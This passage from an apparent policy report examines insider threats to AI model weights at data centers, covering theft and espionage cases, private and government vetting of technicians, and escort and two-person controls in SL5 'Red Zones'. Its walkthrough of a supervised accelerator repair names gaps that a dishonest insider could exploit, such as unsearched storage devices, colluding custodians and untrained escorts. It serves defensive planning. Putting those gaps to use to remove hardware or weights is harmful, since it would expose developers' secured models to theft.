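US prosecutors described such an operation in 2018, when they charged Chinese intelligence officers, several hackers and two employees of a French aerospace manufacturer's office in Suzhou, China. The manufacturer was developing a jet engine with an American partner. One employee allegedly put malware on a company computer for the officers in January 2014. The other, who was responsible for the office's IT security, allegedly warned the officers when foreign police told the company about the malware. The defendants do not seem to have stood trial. Both insiders were direct employees at the company's own site, and the company would have relied on one of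 them to investigate the other. A developer that builds its own campus in a country whose government wants its models would face the same difficulty.

In 2020, an attempt to plant malware in Tesla's network failed because an employee reported it. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, offered a worker at the company's Nevada factory $1 million to introduce the malware. The worker told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and the worker helped agents record later conversations. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021. No technical control stopped him, so Tesla depended on the worker thinking the offer was worth reporting and trusting the company enough to report it. A contract worker could have done the same, but might have been less sure whom to tell.

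Criminals had more success with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which disclosed in May 2025 that they had bribed customer support staff outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals then demanded $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay. The company estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million. It had already dismissed some of the workers after its monitoring caught them opening records they had no reason to see, but it recognized the incidents as one campaign only when the ransom demand arrived. The workers, many of them outsourced, used logins and never went near a server, so the case is better evidence about bribery than about physical access.

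Two direct employees did more strategic damage. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, also from the Washington prosecutors, reports that Peter Williams sold his employer's national security software to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centers while setting up a business in China, and a California jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. Google, one of the most experienced operators in the world, kept the badge log itself, and the log was wrong because two employees cooperated.

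### The public record on model weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed one since.

Weights have leaked, however, through people who legitimately had a copy and did not need to enter a data center. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sending it to approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive attributed the leak to an employee of an early customer.

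The closest recent incident occurred in April 2026, when data-labeling contractors accessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' internal models, reports that this happened on the day the model's limited release began. Its brief, second-hand account mentions no loss of weights. The contractors could use the model but could not take a copy of it.

The essay lists other lapses. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging. The essay rates the leading companies' security at roughly RAND's SL3. If that is right, their controls should already stop a typical dishonest technician, but the rating covers whole companies and provides no evidence about particular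 data centers.

All of these incidents happened through remote access or by mistake. That may mean people in the data hall are a minor route to a developer's secrets, at least while easier ones exist. It may also mean that companies notice remote or accidental incidents more often, since a model on a public website or a misused key is hard to miss.

### What undetected theft does to the evidence

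Cases often came to light more through luck or someone outside the company than through the company's controls. A witness near the building led to the discovery in Iceland, and a shop full of labeled government phones did in Virginia. Coinbase understood the scale of its problem when the criminals wrote to it. Copied model weights would not turn up in a shop, and a foreign state that had them would have good reason to keep quiet.

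An absence of public thefts proves little about how often thefts happen. As a rough calculation, suppose that the large AI campuses have operated for a combined N years, thefts happen at a rate of r per campus per year, and a fraction d of them become public. The chance of having no public theft so far is e^(-N × r × d), which falls below 5% once N × r × d exceeds about 3. A rate above 3/(N × d) would therefore be hard to reconcile with the record.

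| Share of thefts that become public | Highest rate consistent with no public case in 100 campus-years |
|---|---|
| All | 3 per 100 campus-years |
| Half | 6 per 100 campus-years |
| One in ten | 30 per 100 campus-years |
| One in a hundred | 300 per 100 campus-years |

The 100 campus-years are an illustration, and the table gives upper limits rather than estimates. I don't think the true rate is anywhere near the bottom row, because moving terabytes out of a hall is difficult and few people would know what to do with them. But the clean record is evidence that technicians are harmless only to the extent that victims would notice and tell the public.

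Both steps are doubtful. The Icelandic owners who stayed quiet were protecting their relations with investors, and AI developers that are raising money or preparing a stock market listing have the same motive. Victims may not find out even when there is a criminal case. Wisetek's name does not appear in the papers in Parekh's case, and Marks worried that some of Wisetek's other customers might not learn about the thefts.

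### Employees and contractors

| Insider | Relation to the victim | Target | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic guard | Not established | Bitcoin mining machines | Probably money |
| Wisetek driver | Supplier's employee | Phones, laptops and other devices | Money |
| Justice Department worker | Contractor | Phones | Money |
| City agency's IT manager | Employee | Laptops | Money |
| Super Micro defendants (alleged) | Two employees and a contractor | Export-controlled servers | Sales |
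| French firm's Suzhou staff (alleged) | Employees | Jet engine technology | Recruited by Chinese intelligence |
| Tesla worker | Employee, who reported the offer | Company data | None, despite a $1 million offer |
| Coinbase support staff | Largely outsourced | Customer data | Bribes |
| Peter Williams | Employee | National security software | Up to $4 million |
| Linwei Ding | Employee | AI chip and data center documents | A business in China |
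| Mistral customer's employee | Customer's employee | Model weights | Unclear |
| Anthropic's data-labeling contractors | Suppliers' workers | Use of the models | Unclear |

The table has four cases involving the victim's own employees and five involving other companies' workers, which is no real difference. These counts leave out the Tesla worker, who did nothing wrong, and the guard and the Super Micro defendants, who don't fit either group. The table is a selection of cases with good public records, and it can't give a rate because nobody knows how many employees and contractors had comparable access and didn't misuse it. At a site like Ashburn, where more than half of the people present on a busy day work for other companies, equal numbers of cases would mean that contractors were slightly safer than employees.

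The two groups do differ in what they took. Except for the city agency's manager, the people who stole equipment for resale from the organization they served worked for a supplier or on contract, and handling that equipment was their job. The people who took secrets of interest to a foreign state or company were all direct employees with broad access to documents or systems and years to learn what was valuable. A contract technician in a GPU hall has a job more like Parekh's than Ding's. On this evidence, the most likely crime at the rack is the theft of an accelerator. A developer that hires the technician directly without limiting his access may make him more useful to an intelligence service.

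Direct employment could have helped in one respect, because a developer that fires its own technician knows why and can keep him out of every site it runs. Wisetek fired Parekh after the thefts came to light in 2023, and he went to a similar company and did much the same thing there. He had no criminal record, and prosecutors didn't charge him until December 2024, so a search of court files before then would have found nothing. If a landlord fires a technician without telling its tenants, a developer renting space there may encounter him again at another landlord's building.

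## Whether a private employer can vet these workers well enough

A developer that wants to trust its technicians has to check more than court records. How much more it can check depends on the law, its budget and whether the government will share what it knows. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard contains the most detailed private plan for vetting staff.

### Five levels for staff

Thiergart and colleagues sort every position into one of five Sensitivity Levels, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of model weights at SenL-5. The employer assigns the level based on what the job gives a person access to, and reviews it once a year. The level determines how deeply the employer checks someone, how closely it watches them afterwards and what they must agree to. The draft describes the lowest and highest levels best and leaves the full definitions to a separate framework document.

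| Level | Screening | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure packet, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure packet | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet | Closer than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with references | Closer again | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that some actions need two people |
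| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Also follows rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure packet is a "Private SF-86". The real SF-86 is the form people fill in when a US agency considers them for a security clearance. It runs to more than 100 pages and asks where applicants have lived and worked, who their relatives are, which foreigners they know, how much they owe and whether they have used drugs. A federal investigator then checks the answers. An employer can ask similar questions, but it can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. It also has a weaker deterrent against lying, because lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to an employer normally risks only losing the job.

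Repeat screening hardly varies between the levels. Over five years an employer would screen a weight custodian four or five times and an office worker three times, so the two differ mainly in interviews and monitoring. Employers would also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or sets off an alarm. Neither scheduled nor triggered rescreening does much about a cabling contractor who is on site for only six weeks, because that worker is screened only once.

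The levels for contract technicians are surprisingly high, because the draft requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to the protected areas it calls Red Zones. A technician who reseats network cards and has never logged in to anything would therefore need the same screening as a custodian of the weights, or would have to work under a custodian's supervision. The same requirement applies to vendors, whoever employs them.

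Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting "inherently limited" and list its adequacy among the main open questions of the standard. They suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. They also cite the limits of vetting as a reason to require two people to approve operations on the weights.

A later version of the screening rule, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, puts a formal partnership with the government first. The partnership would use the government's existing authority to investigate people and decide who is suitable. The Task Force thinks this gives the strongest assurance but may need new law. The SenL levels become the alternative that a developer can adopt by itself, though they would "benefit greatly" from government information. This version drops the phrase "inherently limited"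 and the Private SF-86. The copy is at a web address that doesn't belong to the Task Force, so it may be a working version that the group hasn't adopted. *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a companion page at the same address, dates the update to June 4, 2026.

### What American law lets an employer ask

American employers can check criminal records, but the search is incomplete. A private employer generally can't run an applicant's fingerprints through the FBI's database unless a law authorizes it for that type of job. Instead, it usually pays a screening company to search court records by name and date of birth, county by county. This search can miss a conviction in a county the company didn't check, and it can't identify an offender who has never been caught.

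Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer has to tell an applicant in a separate document that it will order a background report, and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it has to give that person a copy and a chance to dispute it. For jobs paying less than $75,000 a year, which probably include many cleaning and guard jobs, screening companies can't report arrests that are more than seven years old and didn't lead to a conviction. Federal law sets no such limit on convictions, but some states do.

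An employer can't simply reject everyone with a criminal record either. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, advised employers to weigh how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how relevant it is to the job. Blanket bans can be illegal if they exclude some racial groups more than others without a good business reason. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing these cases since 2025, but workers can still sue. California, Illinois and several other states make employers wait before asking about convictions.

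Debt is a more useful warning sign for theft, since most of the recorded insiders wanted money. Federal law allows credit checks with the same consent, but roughly a dozen states restrict them. California exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, and a developer could probably use that exemption for anyone who works near the weights. The exemption is harder to justify for cleaners, even though they have badges for the same hall.

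Some of the SF-86's questions would get a private employer into legal trouble. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars questions about mental health before a job offer. After an offer, an employer can ask them if it asks everyone entering the same job, but once people start work, the questions must be related to the job and necessary for the business. Rescreening every 13 months is therefore legally harder than the first screening. Questions about where someone's relatives were born expose the employer to claims of national origin discrimination, especially if the answers lead to more rejections among Chinese or Russian Americans.

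State privacy law also restricts employers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they describe is feasible in California and Illinois. An Illinois employer needs written consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan, including the scans a modern door reader uses, and workers can sue for damages. Developers have some choice over which state's rules apply, since several of the largest campuses are in states with fewer restrictions, such as Tennessee, Texas and Louisiana.

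Monitoring can also conflict with labor law. NIST, whose control catalog the draft builds on, notes that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behavior and disputes with coworkers. A supervisor's report that a technician is complaining about pay may therefore be a useful warning. But federal law protects workers who complain together about pay and conditions, and an employer that treats those complaints as a security risk may be breaking that law.

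### Polygraphs for guards but not for technicians

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from using lie detectors, with a few exceptions. An employer investigating a specific theft can ask an employee to take a test if it reasonably suspects the employee and the employee had access to what was stolen. It can't fire the employee only for failing or refusing. The federal government can also test employees of its defense and intelligence contractors.

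The exception most relevant to data centers lets companies whose main business is security test people they are hiring to guard valuables, proprietary information or certain sensitive facilities. Model weights seem to be proprietary information, although courts have probably not ruled on this reading.

An outside guard company could ask applicants to take a polygraph test before sending them to the campus. A developer that hired the same people directly could not, because its main business is AI. Guard companies can also request FBI fingerprint searches through participating states under a 2004 law. Employers can therefore check guards, who seldom touch a machine, more thoroughly than the technicians who open the servers.

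Private employers may not lose much by being unable to use the polygraph. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2003 and worked through an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. With an optimistic estimate of the test's accuracy, a threshold strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Any screening for a rare offense has the same problem. Suppose one of 1,000 technicians works for a foreign service, and an employer's interviews catch such a person half the time and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The employer would flag about 50 honest technicians and have an even chance of flagging the spy. It would then have to decide what to do about the people it flagged, and it couldn't lawfully use their birthplace as grounds for suspicion.

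### Citizenship and foreign contacts

US law mostly forbids an employer worried about foreign intelligence services from hiring only US citizens for the data hall. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers with at least four workers from rejecting refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents because they aren't citizens. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A developer that trains a commercial model usually isn't subject to such a requirement.

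Export controls treat refugees, people with asylum and permanent residents as US persons, who can have the same access as citizens. Companies have often assumed that these controls give them a legal reason to restrict hiring by citizenship. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum, which SpaceX had defended by citing export law. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so it did not produce a ruling.

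Employers have more freedom to ask about conduct. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, recommends that AI labs decide whom to trust based on access and risk. It points to a rule in the US arms export regulations under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from controlled equipment or data. Companies covered by the rule can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there. The SenL duty to report foreign contacts works in much the same way, and it is defensible if it applies to everyone at that level, including technicians with no foreign relatives.

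A recruited technician won't report contact with the recruiter. But a duty to report contacts still gives an honest technician a routine way to mention a strange offer, as a Tesla worker did in 2020, and it lets an employer dismiss someone for hiding a contact without having to prove espionage. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen people who have spent most of their lives outside the United States, where a private employer may find few records it can check.

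### The contractor's worker and the owner of the building

Nearly all of these rules apply to staffing agencies as they do to developers. An agency needs the same consent for a background report and can't reject applicants because of their national origin. But the agency normally orders the report, sees the results and tells the client that the worker passed, so the client may never learn what the check covered.

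A developer could insist on screening the agency's workers itself or on setting the criteria. Lawyers often advise against close involvement, because a company that chooses, supervises and disciplines another firm's workers may become their joint employer. That can make it liable for unpaid wages or discrimination and, in some cases, require it to bargain with their union. A company can require a check as a condition of entry without taking over the rest of the employment relationship, but the risk grows the more it behaves like an employer, which gives clients a legal reason to know little about the contractors in their buildings.

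Hiring the technicians directly removes that problem, since the developer is then already their employer. Owning the building does not remove it, and none of the federal rules on credit, polygraphs, disability or citizenship depend on who owns the building. But the owner can refuse visitors, so it can keep out an agency's technician without firing anyone, and therefore without acting as the employer.

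### What a government clearance would add

A government investigator can search FBI files, other agencies' records and, where relevant, intelligence that no private company may see. The intelligence matters most when a foreign service has recruited the technician, because the service's other activities may have left a trace. Investigators also interview neighbors and former colleagues for the more sensitive clearances, and intelligence agencies can require a polygraph.

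Technicians can't apply for a security clearance themselves, and a developer can't apply for them just because it wants its staff cleared. The government clears people who need access to classified information, and their employer must first have a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the employer for a specific classified contract. The weights of a commercial model aren't classified, so looking after them doesn't qualify a contract technician for a clearance.

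Each firm in the chain would also need its own facility clearance if its staff needed access. A developer could have a clearance and still have to keep out a cabling company or chiller maker that lacked one. The government examines a firm's foreign owners before it grants a facility clearance, and may require changes to how they control the business. This could complicate work at sites like those that Theseus, which has foreign investors, will run for Anthropic. A developer that owned the site and employed the staff could avoid these extra clearances, so this is one of the few areas where ownership has a real legal advantage.

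In 2024 and 2025, a top-secret clearance for a contractor took about eight months on average, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases, and a secret clearance took four to five months. The agency in charge was reducing its backlog, so the wait may be shorter now. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. If top-secret clearances still took eight months, a developer that needed them for its technicians and began on the day it decided would miss that target. To meet it, the developer would have to start earlier and clear people it might never need.

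The government's repeat checks used to be less frequent than those in the SenL levels. Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the rules for federal cloud services, lists a new investigation every five years for top-secret clearances, every ten for secret and every 15 for confidential. Agencies have largely replaced those intervals with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for new entries about people with clearances. An employer could buy similar monitoring of criminal records, but not of the government's own files.

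Government vetting has also failed at times. Edward Snowden was a contractor with a top-secret clearance when he copied documents from the National Security Agency. The Justice Department accused USIS, a private company that investigated applicants for the government, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without finishing its own quality reviews. An investigation also covers only a person's past, so it can't guarantee that the person will stay honest. Snowden seems to have turned against the agency while he was working for it.

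### The June 2026 memorandum

The day after the Task Force's web copy changed, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. Section 4(c) orders the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint security tests and better physical protection for data centers. The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, 2026.

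The wording gives developers little to plan on. An agency could satisfy the order by sharing threat reports without vetting any technicians. The memorandum doesn't specify which workers would qualify, whether contractors count, who pays, or whether agencies would run full investigations or only check names against their records. It doesn't require the agencies to publish what they arrange, and it gives companies no enforceable rights. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, describes the effort as voluntary.

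A search of names against government records would be the cheapest useful version, and it could be quick enough to use for contractors. But the agency would have to decide how much to tell the employer. If it said only "no," the developer would have to turn a technician away without knowing why, and the technician might have nobody to appeal to. A fuller answer would expose intelligence sources. The government already has procedures for explaining and appealing denied clearances, but only for people it has agreed to consider for one.

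Developers might also hesitate to depend on help that an administration could withdraw. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, the Pentagon had earlier named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and the company filed two lawsuits. If the government had also been vetting the technicians in Anthropic's data halls, it would have had another way to pressure the company. A law that let any qualifying developer request checks would be harder to use this way than a partnership.

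Some people who work on AI security want government to go further. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the Security Levels, proposes a national program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The program has five parts, one of which is personnel security, and would give developers and the government the option of SL5 protection for AI systems if it became strategically important.

### Nuclear plants and their temporary crews

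American nuclear plants already combine private hiring with government records for large numbers of contractors. Each of the country's 94 operating reactors shuts down every 18 to 24 months to replace some of its fuel. The shutdown usually lasts a month or a little longer and can bring in more than 1,000 temporary workers, which may be more than the plant's permanent staff. That makes about 47 to 63 shutdowns a year, nearly all in spring and autumn. If each needed 1,000 extra people, plants would have to grant temporary workers access around 50,000 to 60,000 times a year, though many would be the same people traveling from plant to plant.

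A nuclear plant's operator decides who may enter its protected area without an escort, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the minimum checks. The operator has to confirm the person's identity, check past employment, credit and reputation, and arrange a psychological assessment. Federal law lets it send fingerprints to the FBI, which private employers in most industries can't do. Everyone takes a drug and alcohol test before getting access and may be tested at random afterwards. The operator runs enough random tests each year to cover half the workforce. Supervisors and colleagues are trained in what to watch for, and workers have to report their own arrests.

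These rules cover both a contractor's welder and the plant's own engineer, and the operator is responsible for both. The operator can rely on a contractor's screening program only after checking that it meets the NRC's rules, and NRC inspectors can examine the records. No contractor at a nuclear plant can offer to work to a lower standard, but at a data center a developer might have to persuade several employers to accept its standard.

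Plants can use temporary crews because they share screening results. A worker who left one plant in good standing within the past year needs only an update at the next, and operators can see whether another plant has refused someone. A shared list like this would have flagged Parekh, the Wisetek driver, at his second disposal company. Data center operators have no equivalent. If they created one privately, whoever ran it would probably count as a credit reporting agency and would have to let workers see and dispute their entries, which seems reasonable for a list that could end someone's career.

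Nuclear plants repeat their criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for guards, reactor operators and others in the most sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues propose much more frequent checks, every 13 months. Nuclear plants rely more on daily observation, drug tests and the duty to report, all of which continue between checks.

The system has missed people. A laborer who passed the screening worked for contractors at several nuclear plants in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland between 2002 and 2008. Yemeni forces arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda, though officials said they had no sign that he had harmed the plants. In Belgium, which also vets nuclear workers, somebody inside the Doel plant drained the oil from a turbine in August 2014. The damage kept the reactor shut for about four months, and investigators have not publicly identified anyone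 responsible.

Nuclear plants are also easier to staff this way than GPU halls. Plants schedule outages more than a year ahead, so contractors can submit names early, and a plant that finishes a few days late loses money but doesn't fall behind competitors. AI campuses bring in crews as chips arrive and make repairs every day. Their closest equivalent to an outage is a fail-in-place hall, where failed hardware is left until a repair crew comes every few months. A developer could send that crew's names to a screening office weeks before each visit.

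### Cleared technicians in classified clouds

Cloud companies have run data centers for classified work for more than a decade. Amazon opened a region for the CIA in 2014 under a contract worth about $600 million, and later added one for material classified as secret. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell computing for classified work. Amazon's job advertisements for technicians in its top-secret halls have asked for an active top-secret clearance and, for some posts, a polygraph.

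The cloud company still employs the technicians and the government vets them, which is close to the first path in the Task Force's revised rule. A manufacturer's engineer without a clearance has to work under escort, and the operator keeps or destroys failed parts that held classified data. The arrangement works because the customer pays for all of it, including the time people spend waiting for a clearance. Nobody outside the companies and agencies seems to know how many technicians work in these halls, what they cost compared with ordinary ones, or how many security incidents there have been.

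The objection that classified regions are too small to be a model for an AI campus is getting weaker. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity, about as much power as the largest AI campus uses today. The total includes regions for sensitive but unclassified work, where staff don't need clearances, and Amazon would spread it over several sites. Even so, the company will have to find many more cleared people who can repair accelerators, and will recruit them from the same limited group as other contractors.

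A commercial developer couldn't use the government's clearance system without a classified contract, and the contract wouldn't cover the rest of its data halls. It might be able to keep its most valuable weights in the part of a site that did government work, if the government agreed. That would put its commercial work under government accreditation, and non-citizens on its research staff would have trouble getting access.

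| | SenL-5, draft | US nuclear plant | US classified cloud | Australian critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the check | The employer, from private sources | The plant operator, with FBI records | Federal investigators | A government office, at the operator's request |
| Who decides | The employer | The plant operator, under NRC rules | A federal agency | The operator |
| Repeat checks | Every 13 months | Every three or five years, with random drug tests | Mostly continuous vetting | Set by the operator's own plan |
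| Temporary contractors | Full screening or an escort | Full screening, which other plants can reuse | Need a clearance and a cleared employer, or an escort | Included if their access is critical |

### Background checks in Australia, Britain and Canada

Australia comes closest to offering a private data center what the American memorandum only suggests. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers sectors such as energy, ports, water and data storage. Rules from 2023 require many operators in those sectors to have a written plan for managing risks, including those from their own people. Operators must identify their critical workers, meaning employees, contractors and subcontractors who have access to or control over an essential part of the site and whose absence or misconduct could cause serious damage. Only people whom the operator has assessed as suitable may have that access.

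The operator can do the assessment with the help of AusCheck, a government office that already screened airport and seaport workers. AusCheck confirms a person's identity and right to work, checks their criminal history and asks the domestic intelligence service, ASIO, for a security assessment. It then reports to the operator, which decides whether to grant access. The worker needs no access to classified information, and the employer needs no facility clearance. American law doesn't currently provide for such a government check against intelligence records on ordinary data center technicians.

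The Australian requirement is less strict than it sounds, because operators can assess people another way if they explain the method in their plan. The government doesn't publish how often an AusCheck result keeps someone out of a data center. A security assessment also depends on ASIO having heard of the person. Someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruited last month, or who only wants to steal accelerators, would pass.

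Britain and Canada tie their vetting more closely to government work. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) covers contractors whose staff have national security vetting. It requires these contractors to keep looking after vetted workers, including those in their supply chain, as carefully as a government department would. This addresses a weakness of clearances, since a subcontractor may know little about a worker after the investigation ends. Inspectors from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, assess an operator's pre-employment screening and vetting as part of its security plan. The Government of Canada's *Personnel security screening overview* limits screening to organizations that need access to sensitive information or secure sites, or that need a government contract, subcontract or lease with security requirements. A Canadian developer with no such connection would be in much the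 same position as an American one.

The Australian act's definition of a critical data center focuses on companies that store or process data as a service for governments or other critical infrastructure. A large cloud or colocation operator would probably qualify, so technicians working in its data centers could go through AusCheck. An AI developer that built its own campus and used it only for its own models might not qualify, and would then have to screen its technicians using private sources.

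## Whether escorts, pairs and logs can control the work

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard adds rules for the work itself, because someone who passed screening may still be dishonest. These rules also cover people employers can't screen deeply, such as a chiller mechanic who visits twice a year.

### The draft's rules for a Red Zone

A hall that runs a protected model would be a Red Zone under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. Only SenL-5 staff may enter it unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times (two-person integrity). Anyone else, including a vendor or a SenL-4 employee, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs everything they do. Every entrance and exit has two interlocking doors with a space between them. People must prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors detect anyone who tries to follow another person through.

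A visiting engineer would therefore normally have two SenL-5 custodians nearby, even if only one of them is the escort. If an accelerator takes two visiting engineers to lift, replacing it could put four people at one rack. The escort rule doesn't limit how many visitors one custodian may watch.

The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare, so it doesn't yet have controls for maintenance or for disposing of old parts. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on existing government baselines, which include such controls. The rules are still at the trial stage. According to MATS, a research training program, the Task Force is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs.

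### One replacement under supervision

Suppose an accelerator fails in a Red Zone and the warranty requires an engineer from the manufacturer.

Nobody may open a machine without a work order, so unordered work stands out in the records. This rule does not protect against someone who deliberately causes a fault to get a work order, or who can edit the repair queue.

Next, somebody approves the visit. The draft requires two people to authorize sensitive operations, especially those that involve protected models or their encryption keys, but the developer decides which other actions count. If the developer includes opening a server, the second approver can check that the order matches a real fault. The approver can also insist that staff first clear the machine's volatile memory and either remove its drives or disconnect and secure them. A maintenance control in NIST's catalog, reproduced in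 Aerospace Corporation's *MA-5(1)*, requires these steps when the worker lacks the necessary clearance. They probably protect the weights better than anything the escort does later, though they don't protect the neighboring racks, which are still running. At ten to twenty repairs a day, the approvers would sign between about 3,700 and 7,300 orders a year, and many would soon sign without reading.

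The interlocking doors at the entrance stop a stranger with a borrowed badge, and they would make it harder for one employee to badge in for another, as a colleague did for Linwei Ding at Google. They don't stop an authorized person with bad intentions. They also don't detect what people carry, so a visiting engineer's laptop and USB storage would get through. The draft bans wireless devices in Red Zones, so the site would have to inspect the engineer's equipment or, more simply, lend out tools that never leave the building.

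The replacement part needs checking before it goes into the server. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. They also recommend physical inspection of critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These checks should find counterfeits and design flaws that affect a whole batch, but they are much less likely to find one altered card. A site that tests 50 cards from a delivery of 1,000 has a 5% chance of picking the single card that someone changed. Somebody could also switch a card in the storeroom after the inspection, although attestation should expose a substitute that lacks the expected key.

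During the swap, the custodians can see whether the engineer opens the wrong server, plugs in an unexpected device or pockets a part. They are unlikely to notice a harmful act that looks like part of the repair. Opening the rack also removes a layer of shielding. The draft requires shielded enclosures around machines that process protected models, because equipment gives off signals that a spy could record. While the rack door is open, only the room's shielding remains.

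The site can then keep the old accelerator, destroy it in front of two witnesses, or return it to the manufacturer for credit. Even without power, the card may hold firmware and keys in permanent storage. Requiring two signatures and a serial number at each handover makes it harder for one person to steal the card, but it wouldn't have stopped the two Wisetek drivers, who could have signed for each other.

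The doors record when the engineer leaves. A search at the exit would easily find an accelerator, but a small storage device is harder to find. The draft's rule on doors covers exits but doesn't require a search.

Finally, somebody compares the repair order, door log, escort's notes, serial numbers and the server's record of when it lost power, which should all agree. A mismatch could reveal an unexplained twenty minutes or a part that never reached the storeroom. But a discrepancy that staff find the next morning does little against a thief who has already left with a drive, and custodians who collude can write matching notes. In New Zealand's rules for top-secret areas, published by the country's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, the stated purpose of a visitor log is to help with a later investigation.

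### Escorts who know less than the people they watch

The best-documented test of escorting comes from remote maintenance at the US Defense Department. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Because the department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, Microsoft used Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, as go-betweens. An engineer met the escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's systems after little checking.

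Many escorts couldn't judge what they were copying. Insight Global, a staffing contractor, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only a bonus. Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China, and one member told ProPublica that the escorts couldn't tell whether the work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort wouldn't know if a script with a harmless name did something else. He said an escort at least provided "a recording and a witness," and he thought the damage an engineer could do was limited.

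Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests. A former vice president said audit logs would show problems. These safeguards might have caught an attack. ProPublica reported no confirmed attack and acknowledged that it is difficult to know whether any of the engineers carried one out.

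The NIST control on maintenance staff already required escorts to be both fully cleared and "technically qualified," and FedRAMP, the US program for approving government cloud services, includes that control in its requirements. The escort rule in the SL5 draft requires only the clearance. A SenL-5 custodian has passed the strictest private vetting available but may never have repaired a server. A complete version of the standard would probably inherit the requirement for technical skill from the government baselines. Until then, a site that followed only the draft could hire escorts for their clearance, much as Insight Global did.

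The reforms mainly changed which engineers may do the work. Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft said in July 2025 it would stop using China-based staff to support its cloud services for the Defense Department. *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation* (Dudley, 2025) reports that new Pentagon requirements in September banned vendors from using personnel from adversarial countries and required escorts who understand the system they are giving access to. Logs must record the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer, the commands, and any changed settings. A law signed in December extended the ban to direct or indirect access by people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica also found a similar arrangement in another Microsoft cloud for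 government customers, and Microsoft declined to say whether it would keep using digital escorts.

Escorts in a GPU hall are easier to train than the digital escorts, because physical repairs are more repetitive than software work. One digital escort told ProPublica that nobody could train for everything the job involved. An accelerator replacement follows a published manual, so a site could train escorts on its ten or twenty most common repairs and tell them to stop any work that departs from the manual. An escort who repairs servers for a living would be even better.

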